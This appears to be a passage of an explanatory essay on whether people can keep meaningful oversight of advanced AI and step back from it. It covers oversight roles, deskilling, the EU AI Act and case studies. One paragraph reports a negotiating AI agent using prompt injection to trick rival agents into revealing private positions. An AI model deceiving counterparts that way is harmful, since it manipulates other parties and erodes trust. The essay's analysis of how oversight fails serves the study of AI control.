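# Staying in the loop with superhuman AI, and whether people could step back from it

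## The claim that people can step back from AI and keep control

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is how people watch what AI systems do, correct them and, if necessary, switch them off. Many plans for advanced AI assume that switching off will stay possible, and that people can hand work to machines, follow it through an interface (anything that carries information and commands between a person and a system, from a screen to a brain implant), and withdraw when they choose without losing control. This assumption matters most for superhuman AI, which outperforms the best humans in one particular field or in nearly all fields.

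Imagine a manufacturer that gives its purchasing to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and use other software to do it. The agents request quotes, negotiate price and delivery, and place the orders. A manager who once led a dozen buyers now monitors a list of open deals on a dashboard and can suspend them with a button. The directors believe they could go back to human buyers at any time.

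Parts of this firm already exist. In 2021 the shipping company Maersk set agents from a startup called Pactum to negotiate freight contracts with its carriers, and O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a system that runs the whole process by itself, from first contact through several rounds of bargaining. Elsewhere, purchasing staff still choose the winning supplier, weigh the commercial trade-offs and handle the expensive exceptions, according to *From Automation to Autonomy* (Romano, 2026). A trade article, CPOstrategy's *AI is transforming the operating model faster than anyone expected* (2026), contains a forecast that autonomous agents will eventually handle as much as 90% of what firms spend with outside suppliers. Trade forecasts warrant some skepticism, but firms are clearly moving toward giving agents more of this work.

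### The argument in four premises

Written out, the directors' belief is an argument. Call it the step-back argument:

1. A person at the interface can tell when to intervene.
2. Rivals who do without such a person do not drive out those who keep one.
3. Stopping stays affordable.
4. The people who would stop the system still have the power to make it happen.

If all four hold, people can step back: they can reduce or end their use of AI and keep control of what follows.

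Suppose the manager sees on her dashboard that a steel contract closed 3% below last year's price. Whether that is a good deal depends on what other mills were charging that week and what the agent conceded about late delivery, and the dashboard may show neither. She has to pick out the bad deals among hundreds that look fine, and the capability gap (the difference between what the system can do or judge and what its supervisor can) makes this harder. Some failures would be nearly invisible. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* describes negotiations between AI agents in which one of the strongest used prompt injection (text that another AI system mistakes for an instruction) to trick its opponents into revealing their private positions. If a supplier's agent did that to the manufacturer's, the manager would see only a slightly worse price.

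The system often also chooses what its supervisor sees. The AI company Anthropic has announced an assistant, Claude Duet, that it says "keeps working when you step away", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. Claude Duet asks permission before it pays for anything or signs a document, which is a real safeguard. But it also watches the user's email and calendar all day and brings up only what it classes as needing human attention, and Anthropic concedes that it can misjudge urgency.

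Premise 2 is about competitive pressure in the market, the disadvantage borne by those who keep people in decisions when their rivals do not. Suppose the manager takes two days to read each large contract before it goes out. A competitor with nobody in her position signs within the hour and gets the cheap steel. This disadvantage need not be fatal. If her reading catches mistakes that would cost more than the delay, her company comes out ahead. The premise therefore depends on whether human review saves more than it costs, which can change as the agents improve.

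Going back to human buyers would also be hard. The dozen buyers have found other jobs, and their knowledge of which supplier pads its quotes left with them. The market may have changed too. O'Reilly advises sellers to rebuild their commercial systems around AI buyers, with product information in machine-readable form, and a human buyer who returned to such a market would find it designed for machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough measure of how hard it would be to stop using AI. Researchers at the company said what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These trades were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, but the amounts are still large.

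A firm can satisfy either premise 3 or premise 4 without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. The manufacturer may have the money to rehire people while the manager has no say in whether it does, because the directors like the savings and the production department has planned its year around them. She has a button to stop the agents, but whether people then take over purchasing depends on others who may want the agents to continue.

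All four premises concern the day of withdrawal, which may come years after the handover, but the directors tend to check them on the day of the handover, when the buyers still work there. Confidence in each premise also doesn't justify equal confidence in all four together. If a director gave each one a 90% chance, the chance that all four hold would be about 66% if they were independent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and could be anywhere from 60% to 90% depending on how they are linked. They are linked, because dismissing the buyers removes people who could have both judged a deal and taken the work back.

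Premise 1 has a slightly different standing from the rest. A firm could switch its agents off every August, with no idea whether anything had gone wrong, and so leave without a competent supervisor. What it would lack is the ability to leave in time. (The August exercise would be a decent test of premises 3 and 4, for what it's worth.)

The step-back argument doesn't require full control of AI. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and he argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He is considering the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself. Someone could accept his argument and still reply that people don't need to steer a system they are free to stop using. This reply is fair, but it depends entirely on people being able to stop, and Yampolskiy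 counts shut-off mechanisms among the measures that researchers generally regard as temporary at best.

### Two kinds of drift

People who discuss stepping back from AI use the word "drift" for two opposite things. One is drifting away from machines by choice, when people lose interest or prefer human company or human work, and let the systems run without them or not at all. The other is drifting into dependence without choosing it, until stopping a system would do its users more harm than they can bear, even if they have the formal right to stop it. From outside, the two can look identical for years. A manager who no longer opens the dashboard for her company's AI purchasing system may have found better things to do or may have lost the ability to follow it, and the difference shows only when she wants human buyers to do the work again.

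The best-known short statement of drift into dependence comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and wounded many more. Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted it at length. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski as the author only on the following page. As Joy explains in a footnote, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published the manifesto under duress in an attempt to end the bombings. One of the bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called the crimes murderous and criminally insane, but wrote that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". Kaczynski has no authority, but the reasoning does not depend on it. Nor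 was the reasoning new. The novelist Samuel Butler had voiced a similar fear in the 1860s, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 of machines too fast for their supervisors.

Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can. Either the machines then make all their own decisions, or people keep control over them. He argues that the first case could come about without people handing over power or machines seizing it. People might simply "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they have no practical choice but to accept whatever the machines decide. As society grows more complex, people pass more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines are then in effective control,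 and people cannot switch them off because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

In the second case, a small elite controls the large systems and the rest of humanity is superfluous. Kaczynski's versions of this range from extermination to a comfortable life as something like a domestic animal. His language is lurid, but this case includes a possibility that the first leaves out, which is that humans as a species could keep control of AI while nearly every individual human had lost the power that premise 4 requires.

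The first case is the stronger argument because it assumes so little about motives. It involves no hostile machine and no foolish decision. The manufacturer's directors could be right every time they moved another category of goods to the agents, and still end up in a position they would never have agreed to in one step. Kaczynski assumes that machines do all things better than people, but the argument requires only that they do the delegated task better and that people lose the means of doing it themselves.

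Other steps in Kaczynski's argument are weaker. People don't have to delegate to machines just because machines get better results. They keep some decisions in human hands for reasons of law or fairness, and a firm can require a person's signature. A person with good tools may also be able to make decisions that would be too complex without them. Calling a shutdown "suicide" assumes that all the machines are turned off at once, but the manufacturer could take back decisions about office supplies this year and steel the next. Kaczynski asserts that stopping would be ruinous but doesn't estimate the damage. The passage therefore describes how premises 1 and 3 could fail without anybody deciding that they should, but leaves open how likely this is.

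Joy, who later called for giving up some technologies altogether, took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He may well have been right, but getting used to gradual changes is also how people become dependent, so his answer reassures only those who don't mind becoming dependent.

### The hope of partnership

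A more optimistic view starts from the idea of computers as tools. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a close partnership in which people would "set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria, and perform the evaluations", while computers did the routine work in between. He had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks like plotting graphs and making data comparable. Machines could take over those tasks and leave the judgment to him.

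AI companies now describe their own laboratories in similar terms. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), researchers at Anthropic told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that their work advances mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions by AI.

Licklider also described a worse arrangement, which he refused to call symbiosis. In some automated systems of his day, the remaining operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". The manager at the dashboard is more like those operators than like the scientist with his graphs.

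The second hopeful text is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge gave the name Intelligence Amplification to improving human thought through networks and interfaces, and judged it "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI". If people grow more capable, the capability gap might never open. Vinge had hoped to show that this road was also safer, but admitted that he could not. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and humans have evolved a taste for deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack. He also rejected premise 2 outright, arguing that advances in automation offer such a compelling advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

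Neither man promised that the partnership would last. Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years" and conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He expected a "fairly long interim" of joint work first, which he guessed might last 10 years or 500.

### How far AI has come by late 2026

The interim has not ended overall, but it has in some fields, such as Go, where programs have beaten the best human players for a decade. Agents are advancing quickly on work that a computer can check. After *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Agents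 lag on work that requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses companies' internal data to argue that ordinary work is harder than the tests suggest. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own and 35% of those of four to eight hours, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing some of the core software. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research institute Epoch AI, none met the institute's standard for employees. All these task lengths measure how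 long a person would take, not how long agents run. OpenAI has been testing a mode in which an agent keeps going until someone puts it "to sleep", as Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays from *Wired*. Its agents already do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, and more than a tenth of its researchers run at least 16 agents at once, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A team at the Chinese company DeepSeek estimates that one person can keep track of three to five agents, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel*.

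## What it takes for a person to be meaningfully in the loop

Premise 1 of the step-back argument requires a person who can tell when to intervene. A company that says it has a "human in the loop" may not have one, because people use the phrase for very different jobs. The manufacturer's purchasing manager could hold any of three. She is *in the loop* if no contract goes out until she signs it, since a person in this role must act or approve before the system's decision takes effect. She is *on the loop* if the agents close deals by themselves while she watches the dashboard and can suspend them. She is *over the loop* if she sets a price ceiling and a list of approved mills, then reviews the totals every quarter. People in this last role set goals and limits and review overall results, but not single decisions.

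The first two differ in what would happen if she fell asleep. The company would buy no steel if she were in the loop, but if she were on the loop it would buy whatever the agents agreed to.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their classification on the difference between approving a decision and vetoing one. A well-known scale from 2000 ranks automated systems by how much they decide for themselves. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see this one step on the scale as a change in kind, because the process cannot produce a decision without the person who approves, while the person with a veto can only stop a process that is already running. They call the first role constitutive and the second corrective.

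The manager may correct the agents while watching live, after going through the logs each week, or by setting limits beforehand and adjusting them when she sees how the agents behave. Someone over the loop does the last two. One person can also hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver has to confirm each lane change and can override the route. She cannot stop an emergency braking manoeuvre in time, though she may have set how sensitive the brakes are. So asking whether a human is in the loop makes little sense without specifying the decision.

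### Why a signature is not yet oversight

Baum and Laux claim that only the person at the switch can be overseeing the system. Approving every contract doesn't count, even though it seems to give the manager more power over each one. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the job and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. An approver is part of the process she would be supervising. If she signs everything, the company buys what it would have bought without her, so her signature reduces no risk. Monitoring and intervening do reduce risk, and a person can do both without taking part in every decision. Running a process also creates conflicts of interest for anyone who is meant to find fault with it.

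Some of this is a matter of definition. A manager who reads each contract closely and refuses the bad ones protects the company at least as well as one who watches a dashboard. Baum and Laux would say she holds two roles. They allow this, but want someone independent to look for patterns she may be too close to see. Requiring her approval also has a clear advantage over monitoring, because no contract goes out when she is ill, whereas a watcher protects the company only while she is watching. Their claim is strongest against a manager who signs contracts without reading them. Regulators should worry most about this manager, because her arrangement looks the safest on paper.

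### The five conditions

Whichever position she holds, the manager has meaningful control only if she has the information, time, competence, authority and means to change the outcome. Suppose the cheap steel contract waives all compensation for late delivery. If the dashboard leaves that out, she has no reason to object. If it shows everything but she has 200 contracts to review in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each and may not reach the delivery terms on page 30. A successor who had never bought steel might miss the problem even with time to read that page.

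Authority and means are easier to confuse. The manager lacks authority if she spots the clause but only a director may refuse a contract, and the director is away until Monday. She lacks the means if she may refuse but the agent has already sent a binding acceptance, so her button stops only the next deal. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work.

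Strengthening one condition rarely makes up for the lack of another. Doubling the information on a dashboard doesn't help someone who has only two minutes to use it, and may hinder them.

To be competent, an overseer also needs some independence from the system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an alarm system in intensive care and, after long use, has come to recognise danger the way its models do. She can still override it, but she will probably miss some of what it misses. Automation bias (accepting a machine's output without checking it) and loss of skill can weaken her judgment further.

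People overseeing an AI system can be left unsure whether their work matters if they lack the means to change its behaviour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a small field study in which eight university tutors spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The team used the comments to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before they affected students. Changes to the interface made the work more stimulating and gave the tutors a sense of community, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues attribute this to the missing link between the comments and the assistant's behaviour, which changes to the interface could not provide.

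Sterz and colleagues list four conditions: causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two cover roughly the same things as the five conditions above. The other two depend more on the person than on the job, since they require her to stay focused on a dull task and to want to prevent harm. A manager who earns a bonus on every closed deal could meet all five conditions and still approve bad contracts. The five conditions miss these problems of attention and motive, although employers create much of the problem through the jobs and incentives they design.

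The conditions may also affect one another. For example, people who cannot change an outcome may stop seeing it as theirs. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

### Tracking and tracing

The five conditions describe one person in one post, but another approach looks at the whole arrangement of people and machines. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report and it became a central theme at the United Nations a year later, but it still has no agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den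 Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory by adapting an account of moral responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. The philosophers derived two conditions from this, and a system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A good record doesn't prove that it does, because tracking also depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by checking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Suppose the manufacturer's directors refuse to buy steel made with forced labour, and the agents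 have never bought any. The agents may check for it, or the mills that use forced labour may never have been the cheapest. To meet the tracking condition, the agents would have to reject such a mill even if it were the cheapest. If the directors changed their policy for good reason, the agents' purchases would have to change too.

The second condition, tracing, is that the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it. A drunk driver, for example, may have been unable to control the car when it crashed, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a pilot who will have to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to check it first, or have someone check it.

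A company can't satisfy tracing just by declaring someone responsible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Besides being declared responsible, the safety driver would have needed the right training and a car designed so that a person could act on that responsibility.

Neither condition requires anyone to be in the loop. The relevant reasons may be those of a designer or a legislator, so a car that prevents its owner from speeding can be under meaningful human control, and so can a system that serves bad ends. This makes the two conditions useful for systems that act too fast for anyone to approve their actions. But someone still has to notice when tracking fails, and the five conditions need to hold for that person.

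Another difficulty, Kozlovski argues, is that reasons often don't single out one best action. If one mill is cheaper and the other pollutes less, the directors' reasons may favour neither. The agents will choose one anyway, and the tracking condition alone doesn't determine whether they chose properly.

### Three test cases

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he had minutes to do it. He correctly told them it was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

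Petrov had little information and little time, but he was competent. He explained in later interviews that he knew the system was new and had reason to distrust it, and that he doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. His superiors accepted his report, so he also had enough authority and means. All five conditions held, some only barely, and he still put his chance of being right at about even. The conditions therefore make a good decision possible but don't guarantee one. They also depended on Petrov himself. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. One of them, with the same screens and rules, might have reported the alarm as real.

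The second case is from the Gaza war. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers had spent about twenty seconds on each bombing target that an AI system called Lavender proposed, mostly to confirm that the target was male. It also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

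If the report is accurate, each officer was formally in the loop, since no strike went ahead without approval. Checking the target's sex catches cases where the system has picked a woman, but not those where it has picked the wrong man. An officer who approved 50 targets a day would approve about five mistaken ones, minus the few that this check caught. More time would have helped only if the officers also had evidence to examine. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes the same weakness in military rules that merely require an operator "in the kill chain", because operators often get too little information and time, and the way a system presents information can bias them. Such an approval does not satisfy tracing either, because it identifies an officer who lacks the understanding that tracing requires.

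Risk scores are an everyday example. Spanish police use a system called VioGén, one of several decision-support systems that Kozlovski lists, to evaluate the risk of repeated gender-based violence. Suppose an officer who receives a similar score is allowed to change it, but must write a justification each time, and her superiors mark her down for cases that run late. If she handles 24 cases in an eight-hour day, she has 20 minutes for each. She can accept a score without any extra work, but a justification that takes 40 minutes uses up the time she has for two other cases.

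Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after an override may let a system's output stand if they think they could not explain themselves well. The rules give the officer authority to override the score, but her schedule leaves her little time to use it. Her department would also learn little from its own records, because a low override rate could mean either that officers agreed with the score or that they lacked the time to disagree. Asking her for a short reason whichever way she decides would remove the imbalance, but it would slow down every case.

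### What European law requires

European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many people read this as a demand for someone in the loop. Baum and Laux point out that a person who rubber-stamps every decision might satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding. Companies that build high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues set out, the people in charge must be able to:

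- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

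The list includes four of the five conditions in some form. It omits time, unless a court reads that into "support" or "effectively". Sterz and colleagues also criticise the list for mixing very concrete items, like the stop button, with very vague ones, and for omitting whether the overseer understands the system's input. The requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot for technical standards and courts to decide.

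None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety rules already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm when the overseer is unable to do the job. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid accountability for the results by pointing to the official who supervises it. The official's presence also creates "a false sense of security", so the algorithm gets less scrutiny than it would with no overseer. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

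The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers add a person to an algorithm hoping to get the strengths of both, but often don't specify the person's job. That job might be to correct errors, to justify decisions to the people affected, to take responsibility or simply to slow things down. These jobs need different skills and powers, so someone trained for one may be useless at another.

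Article 14 does better than the rules Green had in mind, because it gives oversight a purpose and says that it must be effective. But builders cannot secure all the conditions for effective oversight. For example, the officer with 20 minutes per case depends on her employer for more time, and her employer wants the cases closed.

### Whether reviewing general-purpose AI defeats its purpose

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that for many uses of general-purpose AI, meaning models that will attempt any task someone can describe in words, even a person who meets all five conditions could not check the output with reasonable effort. The discussion so far has assumed that they could. The paper is about policing and has not yet been peer reviewed.

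Relins and Birks think human review makes sense for the older, narrow kind of AI. A risk score, for example, comes from a system with a known error rate. The officer adds what she knows about the case and decides whether the score fits, without checking the calculations. A general-purpose model does the analysis itself. Suppose an analyst needs three hours to read and summarise 40 witness statements, and a model produces a fluent summary in a minute. To find out whether the model left out the one statement that contradicts the others, a reviewer has to read all 40, which was most of the three hours' work. If she already knows what they contain, she didn't need the summary. Asking the model to explain itself won't help much, because research that Relins and Birks cite has found that such explanations often don't reflect what produced the answer. They call human review of this kind of work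 "incoherent" because the police save time only to the extent that they relax the oversight. They recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is adequate evidence about how it behaves there.

The argument is strong for omissions, which nobody can see from the summary alone. It is weaker where checking takes less work than writing. If the summary quotes a witness and gives the page, the reviewer can confirm the quotation in seconds. "Incoherent" is therefore too strong as a general verdict, since they describe a trade-off that varies from task to task.

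Review can be selective. Liu and Xu propose letting AI decide routine, low-risk matters alone while people make the final decision in high-risk ones. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a classifier produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, this makes the joint decisions more accurate. But the method needs tasks with definite right answers, so it doesn't apply to summarizing 40 statements.

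Relins and Birks also doubt that anyone can pick out the high-stakes cases beforehand. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Many small uses can also have a large combined effect if every officer in a force works from AI-written reports.

Random sampling avoids this objection because nobody has to guess which summaries will matter. If 2% of the summaries contained a serious error, a random sample of 50 would miss them all about 36% of the time, and a sample of 150 about 5% of the time. Reading 150 sets of statements properly is a lot of work, but far less than reading thousands. Sampling also puts the reviewer over the loop rather than in it. She learns how often the model fails and can restrict its use, but she can't help a witness whose statement is missing from a summary she didn't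 sample. Where a summary may lead to an arrest, or to a decision to leave a child at home, someone would still have to read the statements first, and in those cases the police would save little time.

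## How supervising AI wears down attention and skill

A supervisor who meets all five conditions for meaningful control on her first day may fail some of them a year later. The manufacturer's purchasing manager learned to judge steel contracts by negotiating them, but the agents now negotiate them. If watching the agents gradually makes her lose the ability to judge their work, premise 1 of the step-back argument may no longer hold when the company needs it.

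### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants, where operators who had once run the equipment now watched a computer run it. The paper begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to check that the computer is working properly and take over when it isn't.

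Operators who take over from an automated system need skills they no longer use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. These skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

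The operator's knowledge fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have them.

Checking the computer is hard to sustain. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can signal problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator write down the readings doesn't ensure attention either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions faster and better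 than the operator does, so he can't check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

In purchasing, the agents would handle the hundreds of ordinary contracts, and the manager would get a call when a mill went bankrupt halfway through a delivery. She would then have to negotiate with the administrators after two years without negotiating anything, in a market she had followed only through a dashboard.

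Parts of Bainbridge's argument carry over to AI agents better than others. A purchasing manager doesn't need an operator's fine sense of timing, and she can usually take a day to think. Bainbridge also allows that where stopping a process is simple and cheap, the obvious response to a fault is an automatic shutdown, which requires little skill from anyone. Her argument is strongest for things that people cannot simply stop, such as aircraft, which are her example. *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, by Hallsworth, describes the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. When the autopilot cut out over the Atlantic, the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. One of them put the aircraft into a stall, and they misread the instruments. Hallsworth attributes this to skills they had not used for years. A single crash has too many causes to prove the point, but this one closely matches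 Bainbridge's description.

### How attention fails

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. Their position paper draws on other people's research and contains no new experiment. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the way companies now build and use agents makes this worse.

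*Automation bias* can lead people to trust an AI system's answer because it has citations, even though they haven't opened any of them. *Approval fatigue* is a different failure that comes from repetition. If a coding agent asks for permission before every command, a programmer who has approved fifty harmless ones may also approve the one that deletes her files.

*Situation awareness* means perceiving the relevant facts about a situation and understanding them. The manual operators Bainbridge described would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who arrives when the alarm sounds hasn't had that time and has to act on whatever is on the screen.

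These problems need different remedies. A break may cure approval fatigue, but it won't help a well-rested person who trusts the citations. It may even reduce her situation awareness, since the agents keep working while she is away.

Hallsworth, a behavioural scientist, adds that supervisors can suffer from having too much to check or too little. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue, though a survey of this kind can't show that the oversight caused it. A radiologist who signs off on scans that an AI system has already read may have the opposite problem, with so little to correct that she stops looking. The same person can have both problems on the same day, and a measure that makes a bored supervisor more attentive, such as more frequent questions, is likely to exhaust a busy one.

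### Whether experienced doctors lose their skill

Tired people recover after a rest, but a supervisor who loses skill could be unable to take the work back at all. Colonoscopy offers some of the best evidence on whether people lose skill, because doctors' performance already has a standard measure, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

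Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The clinics used the detector only on some days, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the detector arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

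Something other than AI could still explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors with that many more patients may look less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find. She also suspects that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

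Another reason for caution is that, with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. Randomised trials have generally found that such detectors raise the rate. Either the doctors' skill had fallen so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as the patients or the workload, had lowered the rate both with and without AI. The gap is small enough, though, that it could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI may have looked good in earlier trials partly because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

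For a while this was almost the only direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found just this one study that measured how doctors performed without AI after using it.

A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

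| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but kept almost none of that gain after it was withdrawn. Their detection rate was 31.9% before AI and 36.3% afterward, but the difference nearly disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each examination. Some of the doctors who found the fewest polyps did only a few examinations in the last phase.

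The trial can't rule out a small loss, because its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Doctors also estimated polyp size by eye, and the less experienced ones had almost a year and a half between the first and last phases to improve anyway.

Both studies could be right. When the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after people stop using AI. That would support premise 1, since the Norwegian doctors stepped back from AI and did about as well as before. But they had used it for months rather than decades, and all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

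### People who learn with AI

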